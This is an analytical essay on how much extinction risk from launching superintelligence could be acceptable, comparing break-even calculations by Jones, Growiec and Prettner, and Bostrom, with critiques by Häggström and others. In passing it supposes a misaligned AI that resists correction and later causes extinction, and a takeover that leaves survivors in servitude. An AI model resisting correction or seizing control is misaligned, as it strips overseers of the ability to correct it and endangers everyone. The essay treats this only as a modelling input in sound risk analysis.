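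Public tolerance of a risk also depends on more than its probability. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing at Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The risk of death from such activities had been low, and Britain normally reserved formal licensing for activities that could seriously endanger large numbers of people, such as storing explosives. The government introduced licensing anyway, after a consultation showed that the public wanted it. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that people expect from anyone who takes young people on adventures. This suggests that people might reject a risk from a private company's AI product that they would accept from something they had chosen for themselves.

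### Gambles that a limit would rule out

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it can rule out gambles that are well worth taking. Suppose success is worth G = 100 and not launching is worth S = 50, which puts the break-even probability at 50%. If the actual risk is 5%, launching has an expected value of 95, nearly twice the value of not launching. A society with a 1% limit would not launch, and would lose 45 in expected value. The better the future that superintelligence could bring, the more a society loses by following such a limit.

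A defender of the fixed limit can reply that the result of this calculation depends on who estimates G. A developer who claims that success would be worth a hundred times as much as the world without it can justify a 99% risk of extinction, and such a claim is hard to disprove in advance. A fixed limit protects against exaggerated promises. This is a good reason to be suspicious of very high break-even probabilities, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 1% when everyone agrees that the benefits are large.

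A fixed limit also helps little when every available option exceeds it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project under the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the first risk were 15% and the second 30%, both would be unacceptable by their standard, and leaders would have to compare them. HSE allows for such situations by saying that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

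The most important reply to the objection is that the people exposed to the risk haven't consented to it. Someone who finds a 5% chance of death worth taking can accept it for themselves, but a developer who launches superintelligence imposes it on everyone, including people who would have refused and children too young to be asked. HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public is a tenth of its limit for workers, which fits this idea.

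But a refusal to launch also affects people who haven't agreed to it. If superintelligence would cure fatal diseases, some patients will die because others considered launching it too dangerous. Every individual can't have a veto either, since power stations and roads also endanger people who never agreed to them. In practice, consent has to come through politics. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

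A limit might still be needed even if the public approved of the risk. If a well-informed majority voted to accept a 5% risk of extinction, the minority would face that risk against their will. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is meant for cases like this, where the state imposes a risk on people "in the wider interest of society", and it caps the risk that any one of them should have to bear. Someone who thinks the outvoted minority is entitled to the same protection from AI would reject the 5% risk however large the majority. But if a fair vote is enough, the majority could weigh the risk against the benefits, and there would be no fixed limit.

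## Weighing the risk against economic growth and longer lives

A society that weighs the risk instead of setting a fixed limit has to decide how much better life would be if superintelligence succeeded. Two economic papers estimate this numerically and derive break-even probabilities. The Stanford economist Charles Jones wrote *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). All three economists ask what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would do, and their calculations treat catastrophe as extinction.

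The break-even figures run from about 0.0001% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from two assumptions about human welfare that more research on AI wouldn't settle: how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and how poor someone would have to be for their life to be worth nothing to them.

### From consumption to well-being

An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists describe this with a utility function, which turns consumption into a measure of well-being, and with a number called risk aversion, written γ. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the richer person when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

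At γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The gains then have a finite sum, so well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can lift. Jones uses the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption per person, with today's American average as 1. At γ = 1 the function becomes ū + ln c. Being dead has a utility of zero, so the constant ū determines how much better than death an ordinary life is.

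Jones chooses ū to fit the way Americans trade money against small risks of death. Their choices imply that a life with about 40 years left is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Since consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. At γ = 2 this requires ū = 7, so utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's average. The average American today has a utility of 6. Doubling their consumption would raise it to 6.5, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, making a year of life a sixth better than it is now.

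### Running a dangerous AI for some years

Jones begins with an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year for as long as it runs, but carries a risk of extinction in each of those years. He tries annual risks of 1% and 2%, and says that he made up both figures. A planner decides how many years, T, to run the AI. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximize

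e^(−δT) × u(e^(0.1T)),

where δ is the annual risk. The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the well-being of the survivors.

Each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% and adds a chance δ of losing everything. The extra year is worth the risk as long as δ times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than 10%. If δ is 1%, the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That value starts at six years of consumption and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra money.

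How quickly the value of a year of life rises depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c is 4. Consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Under this utility function, the risk is worth taking because the survivors have a utility of 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is better than a certain 6. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years and brings a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

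If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so the planner never starts, whatever γ is. The planner starts only if the annual risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. The result is especially sensitive to the risk estimate under logarithmic utility, where a planner who estimates 1% a year instead of 2% would run the AI and accept a total risk of one third. A safer AI can lead to a higher total risk, since at 0.5% a year the same planner would run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%.

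Jones also points out that rich and poor people would disagree about whether to run the AI. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half years of consumption, and would want to run the AI even at an annual risk of 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and would refuse even at a risk of 1%.

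Assuming that the economy stops growing when the AI is off makes AI look better than it should. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes 2% annual growth without AI. With an annual risk of 1% and γ = 1.01, which makes utility nearly logarithmic, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. At γ = 2 and a discount rate of 4%, the planner wouldn't run the AI at all.

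### A single gamble

Launching superintelligence is more like taking a single gamble than running a machine that people can switch off after four years. In Jones's richer model of this case, AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability p, or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The planner adds up everyone's utility over time, discounting later years at 2% a year. That rate combines 1% for impatience, after allowing for births, and 1% for ordinary deaths.

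The break-even rule is the familiar p* = 1 − S/G, and for γ = 2 it takes only a few lines. A utility of 7 every year, discounted at 2%, has a total value of 7/0.02 = 350. People fall short of that ceiling by 1/c each year, but the shortfall shrinks as they get richer, and its total comes to 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the growth rate. Per person alive today, then,

S = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325,

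G = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7,

and p* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Suppose AI brought infinite consumption on the first day. The shortfall would disappear and G would be 350, so p* would be 25/350, or 7.1%. In Jones's formula, this is 1/7 × 1/2. The first factor is how far people today are below the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. The second is the share of the discounted shortfall that would remain without AI, since ordinary growth of 2% a year would remove the other half. Infinite consumption therefore raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points compared with 10% growth.

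The table gives Jones's break-even probabilities for AI that leaves mortality unchanged and for AI that halves it.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite value, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

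These figures apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute.

### Longer lives as an offset

At γ = 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, this raises the break-even probability from 4.9% to 29%. AI that halved mortality without speeding up growth would justify a risk of 26%.

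Extra years of life keep adding to total well-being even when extra consumption can no longer raise well-being much because it is near its ceiling. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) formalizes this with a discount rate for a population's total welfare, equal to the death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate. In Jones's example, halving mortality lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. This raises the total value of a utility of 7 a year from 350 to 467, so the planner will accept considerable risk to halve mortality.

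In his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh presents both Jones's paper and Growiec and Prettner's as a choice between growth and risk. That description fits Growiec and Prettner's paper better. If we accept Jones's figures at γ = 2, the more important question about superintelligence is whether it would cure diseases that people couldn't cure without it.

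The comparison assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever, but medicine would presumably go on improving. If medicine would halve mortality after 50 years anyway, the break-even probability in the same example falls from 29% to about 20%, and if it would do so after only 20 years, to about 12%. The more medical progress people expect without superintelligence, the less risk they should accept from superintelligence in order to live longer.

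Growiec and Prettner raise a different doubt, likening Jones's offset to a fall in the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. AI might lower that risk, but it might also raise it by helping someone design a deadly pathogen. In any case, they think the danger from misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk AI could remove. This is a good reply to the argument that we need superintelligence to protect us from asteroids. It is less convincing against Jones, whose offset comes from reducing ordinary deaths, which are far more common than extinction events.

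### What happens when the future counts for more

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious about extinction only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. In that case, with infinite consumption and γ = 2, lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.55% reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because an endless future is at stake and even infinite wealth improves each year of it only slightly.

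If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. The discount rate with AI falls to 0.05%, and the break-even probability rises from 30% to 91%. At that discount rate, a utility of 7 a year is worth 14,000, while the future without AI, discounted at 0.55%, is worth about 1,230.

This extreme figure depends on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a death rate half a percentage point lower makes the population grow half a point faster, forever. After 1,000 years there would be almost 150 times as many people as there would have been without AI. The planner accepts a 91% risk of extinction largely for the sake of those additional people.

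Jones anticipates this objection with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% risk of extinction in exchange. So the acceptable risk can be high even without permanently faster population growth. But the planner still has to think that a world with twice as many people, each as well off as before, is twice as good.

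harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tests what happens when the planner drops that assumption. The starting point is a version of the infinite-consumption case in which AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If additional people count in full, the acceptable risk is 52%. It is 36% if the value of a population rises only with its logarithm, and 8% if returns to population diminish still faster. A planner who gives little weight to additional people therefore loses most of the offset. Someone who hopes to live to 200 might still want to take the risk for their own sake, but that is an argument about people who already exist and not about the size of future populations.

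### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. Without it, they expect consumption to grow by 1.75% a year. With it, and provided it shares human goals, they think growth could reach 20–30%, roughly as fast as computing capacity has grown in the past. Their preferred example uses growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic.

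The planner in this example should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives the figure as "0.0028%". The table lists it as the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and the paper's later discussion also uses 0.28%.

Another of their results provides a check. The planner would accept an AI that was certain to lead to extinction at a known date only if that date were at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after year 196 carry e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28%, of the total weight. People in this model are so close to the ceiling that every year is worth about the same to them, so losing all the years after 196 is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

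It also shows how much the conclusion depends on discounting. Many people would be appalled by a technology that was certain to kill everyone in 196 years, even if it made them rich in the meantime. Leigh similarly points out that at a discount rate of 5%, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Growiec and Prettner note that with no discounting, a future without extinction has infinite value, so extinction at any date would rule out the AI.

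Growiec and Prettner also consider a delayed risk, in which AI starts out with the right goals but later resists correction and causes extinction after 50 years. With an added immediate risk of 0.003%, the planner can accept up to a 1.2% chance of this delayed extinction. If the annual risk instead keeps rising as people get richer, the planner in their preferred example should never build the AI.

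The immediate break-even risk depends heavily on γ. With growth at 30% and the discount rate at 3%, it is 45% at γ = 1 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. Whether patience raises or lowers it also depends on γ. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, and at γ = 1 lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% does raise the figure from 45% to 88%. At γ = 1.5, however, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% in their table. Utility has a ceiling at γ = 1.5, and ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it anyway, so a patient planner gains little by getting there sooner. At γ = 1 utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling, so the advantage of faster growth keeps increasing.

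### The point at which life is worth nothing

At γ = 2, Jones's break-even probability is several thousand times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because the two papers set the value of life to zero at different levels of consumption. The differences in growth and discounting are too small to explain the gap.

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, C, and give life at that level a utility of zero. At γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C. If people today consume C₀ times the subsistence level, the two futures are worth

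S = 1/0.03 − 1/(0.0475 × C₀) and G = 1/0.03 − 1/(0.33 × C₀).

The exact break-even probability in their table, 0.00115%, requires C₀ to be about 47,000, as do the corresponding figures for γ = 1 and γ = 1.5. This looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would mean that life is worth nothing to someone consuming one dollar a year. Under Jones's assumptions for γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which reaches zero at a seventh of today's consumption, so the equivalent of C₀ is 7.

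Putting 7 into Growiec and Prettner's formula gives S = 30.3 and G = 32.9, and the break-even probability becomes 7.8%, which removes almost all of the disagreement. If people already consume 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing, they have 99.998% of the maximum possible well-being, so no technology can add much. At seven times that level they have 86%, which leaves enough room for improvement to justify some risk.

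The next table repeats the calculation for each γ. The third column gives the value of a year of life under Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, and the last column uses Jones's figure of six years of consumption instead. The numbers in these two columns follow from the formulas but don't appear in either paper.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk if a year of life is worth six |
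|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

At γ = 1, the papers nearly agree about the value of life, so they give similar answers. But Growiec and Prettner keep the subsistence level fixed as γ rises, which makes the implied value of life rise steeply. With consumption at $40,000 a year, a year of life would be worth about $17 million at γ = 1.5 and $1.9 billion at γ = 2. People who valued their lives that highly would rarely take even small risks, such as crossing a road. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide range of assumptions. Their tables vary risk aversion, growth and discounting but hold the subsistence level fixed, even though it matters more than growth and discounting when γ is above 1.

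At γ = 2, Jones's zero point implies that life is worth nothing on about $5,700 a year and is worse than death on less, yet billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. If we lower the zero point to $1,000 a year, the break-even risk in Growiec and Prettner's formula is about 1.4%, but a year of life for the average American is then worth 39 years of consumption, far more than Americans' choices suggest. When γ is 2, no zero point fits both those choices and poor people's wish to live. A lower γ reduces the conflict. If a year of life is still worth six years of consumption, life becomes worthless at $2,500 a year when γ is 1.5 and at about $100 when γ is 1. This is some reason to doubt the strictest break-even figures, though economists have other evidence about γ, and Growiec and Prettner cite several studies in favour of values above 1.

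Leaving out the constant produces stranger results. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can veto AI development because it fears losing income to the owners of AI. It gives extinction a utility of zero and uses the standard utility function without adding ū. When γ is above 1, that function is negative at every level of consumption, so extinction ranks above any life. A higher extinction risk then weakens the household's reason for a veto. The paper calls this assumption conservative for its purpose and acknowledges that a higher risk would strengthen the case for a veto if extinction carried a more severe penalty.

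For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, the zero point can determine whether a launch is justified. If γ is 1, faster growth justifies a launch under either paper's value of life. If γ is 2, it justifies a launch under neither, and only much longer lives could change that. If γ is 1.5, a launch is justified if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, since the highest acceptable risk is then 16%, but not on Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, which would require the risk to be about 36 times lower.

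## The view that people alive today should accept a high risk

Jones's planner would accept a high risk of extinction if AI made lives longer, partly because longer lives would mean more people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist. Even so, he calculates that launching superintelligence would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

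### A risky operation for a fatal condition

Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom thinks it is more like surgery. He imagines a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The risk of dying during bypass surgery is much higher than that daily risk, but if the surgery succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health.

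Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A successful superintelligence might cure diseases, reverse ageing and help to prevent wars and pandemics, so people might also die because nobody built it.

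Bostrom restricts the argument in two ways. He takes the person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. He also considers only "mundane" factors, meaning those that most educated people wouldn't find outlandish once they accepted the technology. This excludes aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, although he thinks these are important. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that working out the best timing overall would require considering factors he left out.

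### The 97% calculation

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With superintelligence, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He calls this estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

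If a launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The cutoff is therefore

p* = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is the break-even rule p* = 1 − S/G, with S and G measured in years of life. For the general form, let m₀ be the annual death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. A constant death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m. If a year of life has quality q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ with it, then S = q₀/m₀, G = q₁/m₁, and

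p* = 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these cutoffs:

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row assumes that superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. The cutoff is then 1 − 40/60, or one third, if life is no better than it is now. A 10% risk, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, is well below every figure in the table. But someone who puts the risk at 50%, as Irving does, would have to expect much longer or much better lives to accept it.

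A launch could also succeed without bringing long lives, and the formula is surprisingly insensitive to this. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise have the same 40 years as before. Success is then worth an average of 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, which puts the cutoff at 25%. Few people would accept a 25% chance of death for a less than 1% chance of a very long life, which is a reason to doubt that a 1,400-year life is worth exactly 35 times as much as a 40-year one.

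In these formulas, p is the chance that AI kills everyone. A takeover by misaligned AI might leave survivors, so Bostrom says the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than the cutoff, plausibly as high as 100%. But failure could also be worse than death. One reader of the paper worried that most people would end up in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If failure meant a long life as bad as life after success would be good, it would be worth −1,400 instead of 0, and the cutoff would be (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + 1,400), or 49%.

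### When later years count for less

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this reluctance by making the value of x years of life proportional to x^(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. In Jones's model, γ applied to consumption. Bostrom derives a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for γ from studies in health economics and mostly uses 0.26. At that value, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, which lowers the cutoff from 97% to 93%.

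Discounting makes a much bigger difference. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3% a year, which reflects only a preference for having things sooner. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year today, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. The first row below is Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| How people value later years | Cutoff if success brings 1,400 years | Cutoff if success brings 60 years |
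|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 93% | 26% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |
| Both, and life is twice as good after success | 61% | 47% |

The last row, with 1,400-year lives, uses the assumptions that Bostrom makes for most of the paper, so 61% is a fairer summary of his go/no-go results than 97%. He then models cases in which developers can delay a launch and test the system first.

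The discounted figures are probably too high, because Bostrom assumes that people have the same chance of dying every year. Most deaths come late in life, so a typical person will live through more of the next few decades than the model assumes, and those years count most under discounting. If everyone had exactly 40 years left to live, the 44% in the table would be 28%.

The surgery analogy has a related weakness. Without discounting, the cutoff for any given γ depends only on the ratio of the two lifespans. A heart patient who has six months left and would live for 17.5 years after a successful operation therefore has the same cutoff as a healthy person choosing between 40 years and 1,400, because both ratios are 35 to 1. The patient might plausibly accept a 90% risk of death, but a healthy 35-year-old seems much less likely to, since they would be giving up decades of good life. Bostrom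 also tries a different function, under which people become relatively more cautious as the stakes grow, and finds that it can make them considerably less willing to launch early when the discount rate is low and success would greatly improve life.

### Who gains from an early launch

Old people have less to lose from a failed launch. Suppose an 80-year-old can expect 8 more years and a 20-year-old 60, and both discount later years at 3%. If a successful launch would give them 1,400-year lives, Bostrom's formula, with no other adjustments, gives a highest acceptable risk of 80% for the 80-year-old and 34% for the 20-year-old. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore be worth it for the 80-year-old but not for the 20-year-old.

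Old people also lose more by waiting. If each person's death rate stays constant, the 80-year-old has a 46% chance of dying during a five-year delay, compared with 8% for the 20-year-old. It can therefore make sense for a young person to wait for a safer launch that an old person is much less likely to live to see.

Bostrom thinks that sick and poor people should generally prefer an early launch as well, because they have worse lives to lose and more to gain. He argues that people in poor countries are no better able to wait than people in rich countries, because they have fewer years left on average despite being younger.

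He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Since the worse off tend to gain from an early launch, giving them extra weight favours launching sooner. The strength of this argument depends on whether old people count as badly off. They do if we measure by years left to live. If we measure by years already lived, the young are worse off, and their interests favour a later launch.

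Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived for less time. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which would be 30 years for both without the medicine. In rich countries, people now around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to short lives would therefore still favour an early launch there, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many children die young.

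The strongest challenge to his conclusion is a view he calls the "full cup". It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before their seventieth birthday without superintelligence, and all 40 with it. If only those years count, the cutoff is 1 − 36/40, or 10%. It rises to 55% if superintelligence makes life twice as good. People over 70 would have little at stake, so a planner would mostly be protecting the young, who have reason to wait.

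Bostrom replies that people value extra years less in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) in which more than two-thirds of the hospital patients, all aged 80 or over, would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence against the idea that life loses its value at 70, but much weaker evidence that someone's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as their sixtieth.

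Concern for relatives doesn't clearly favour an earlier or a later launch. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom guesses that these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. One reader noted that killing 97% of people at random to give the rest 1,400-year lives would then pass the same test as a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, though most people would find it monstrous. It would pass because everyone's life expectancy before the victims were chosen would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the current 40.

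The reader added that the launch looks even worse than the killing to anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, because the 3% who survive the killing could rebuild. A person who rejects the killing should therefore be reluctant to accept the launch.

Bostrom answered that the go/no-go model is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He introduced the later models because this one leaves so much out. The reader replied that the objection applies to those models too, with a different percentage. That seems right, since someone who accepts a launch with a 60% risk of extinction on the basis of expected years of life has the same reason to accept killing 60% of people at random.

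Bostrom also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. But particular people would also carry out a launch, knowing that it might kill everyone. His more persuasive reply is that a random killing leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, whereas a launch gives everyone the same fate. Someone who cares about equal outcomes could consistently reject the killing and accept the launch, though they would have to value equality more than the much better chance of human survival that the killing offers.

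### Life extension without superintelligence

The 97% figure also assumes that people have no other way to live for centuries. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify launching much later, and he models a world in which the annual death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One reader complained that he covers the speed of safety research in great detail, while his main results implicitly put the chance of an anti-ageing breakthrough near zero.

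The go/no-go formula shows how much this matters. Let z be the chance that medicine would give people alive today 1,400-year lives without superintelligence. Not launching is then worth 40 + 1,360z years, and the cutoff becomes

p* = (1 − z) × 97.1%.

Someone who thinks there is an even chance of such a breakthrough should launch only if the risk is below 49%. A more modest advance would lower the cutoff much less. If ordinary medicine doubled the 40 years to 80, the cutoff would still be 94%.

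Bostrom replied to critics that longevity research has made slow progress, and that even successful treatments might be expensive and slow to reach most of the world. Those are reasonable grounds for a low z, at least over the next few decades. But he also said that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, and anyone who expects today's AI to transform medicine should use a higher z.

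### Whether the paper amounts to policy advice

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. He complains that limiting the paper to existing people serves as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom argue for speed and then say he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations.

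Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But in the same paper he writes that high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting", heads tables "Acceptable AI-risk", and offers the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to advanced AI and then perhaps slowing down before full deployment. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, shared the paper's abstract, which includes the surgery analogy and mentions a person-affecting stance. The statement about policy appears only in the body of the paper. Häggström's fear that people will remember the conclusion without its conditions is therefore reasonable.

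But Häggström's own summary also leaves out some conditions. He says that in some cases the answer in Bostrom's paper is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. This is true if all years count equally and safety research makes no progress. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, Bostrom's answer at the same risk is never to launch.

Häggström's more basic objection is that Bostrom never discusses consent, which a surgeon would need from the patient. Häggström suggests asking for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, rather than of everyone. He expects most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He offers no survey to support this, and one of his readers said they would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%.

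Other critics say the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, since they may also care about their children's happiness or about humanity continuing after they die. Bostrom responded that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible moral outlook. On this understanding, the 61% or 97% is an input to a decision, and someone who also cares about humanity's survival would need a lower cutoff.

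Some decision-makers may act on a narrower view anyway. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Better safety techniques might persuade such actors to launch instead of waiting, so spreading the techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. By Bostrom's reckoning, an 80-year-old head of government who cared only about their own lifespan would have more reason to launch than almost anyone they governed.

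## Why the acceptable risk ranges so widely

Calculations of the highest acceptable risk from superintelligence range from 0.001% to 97%. The table ranks the main break-even figures from the last two sections and gives the assumption that most influences each.

| Break-even risk | Calculation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2 | People already have 99.998% of the well-being that wealth can bring |
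| 0.28% | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | People already have 99.5% of it |
| 4.9% | Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | People already have 86% of it, and AI brings only wealth |
| 29% | Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth, mortality halved | Longer lives, and the larger population they lead to, also count |
| 35% | Jones, γ = 1.01, 10% growth | Well-being keeps rising with wealth |
| 45% | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 | Well-being has no ceiling |
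| 61% | Bostrom, main assumptions | Existing people could live 1,400 years, twice as well as now, but later years count for less |
| 91% | Jones, γ = 2, infinite consumption, mortality halved, little discounting | The population grows faster forever |
| 97% | Bostrom, all years equal | Only the life expectancy of existing people counts |

All nine figures come from the same rule, p* = 1 − S/G, and none of them depends on how dangerous AI is. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the first three rows imply not launching and the other six imply launching.

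All the calculations also assume that extinction is no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and that humanity has no chance of dying out for some other reason if nobody launches. Many people would reject these assumptions.

### One shared risk or many separate deaths

A 10% chance that all 8 billion people die gives each person a 10% chance of dying. So does the certain death of 800 million people chosen at random. Jones's planner considers the two equally bad, but Jones says many people instinctively treat them differently, which could lead to lower cutoffs.

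Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary origin for this instinct, quoting a 2010 paper in which the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argue that natural selection should make us more averse to shared risks than to equivalent separate ones. Imagine a population in which each individual has an even chance of leaving two offspring or none. If the individuals' outcomes are independent, a large population stays roughly the same size from one generation to the next, but if they all have the same outcome, it either doubles or dies out. After ten generations of shared outcomes, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the population is 1,024 times as large, and otherwise it is gone. The average size hasn't changed, but only because of the small chance of a very large population, as Collins explains in *Impatience and aggregate risk*.

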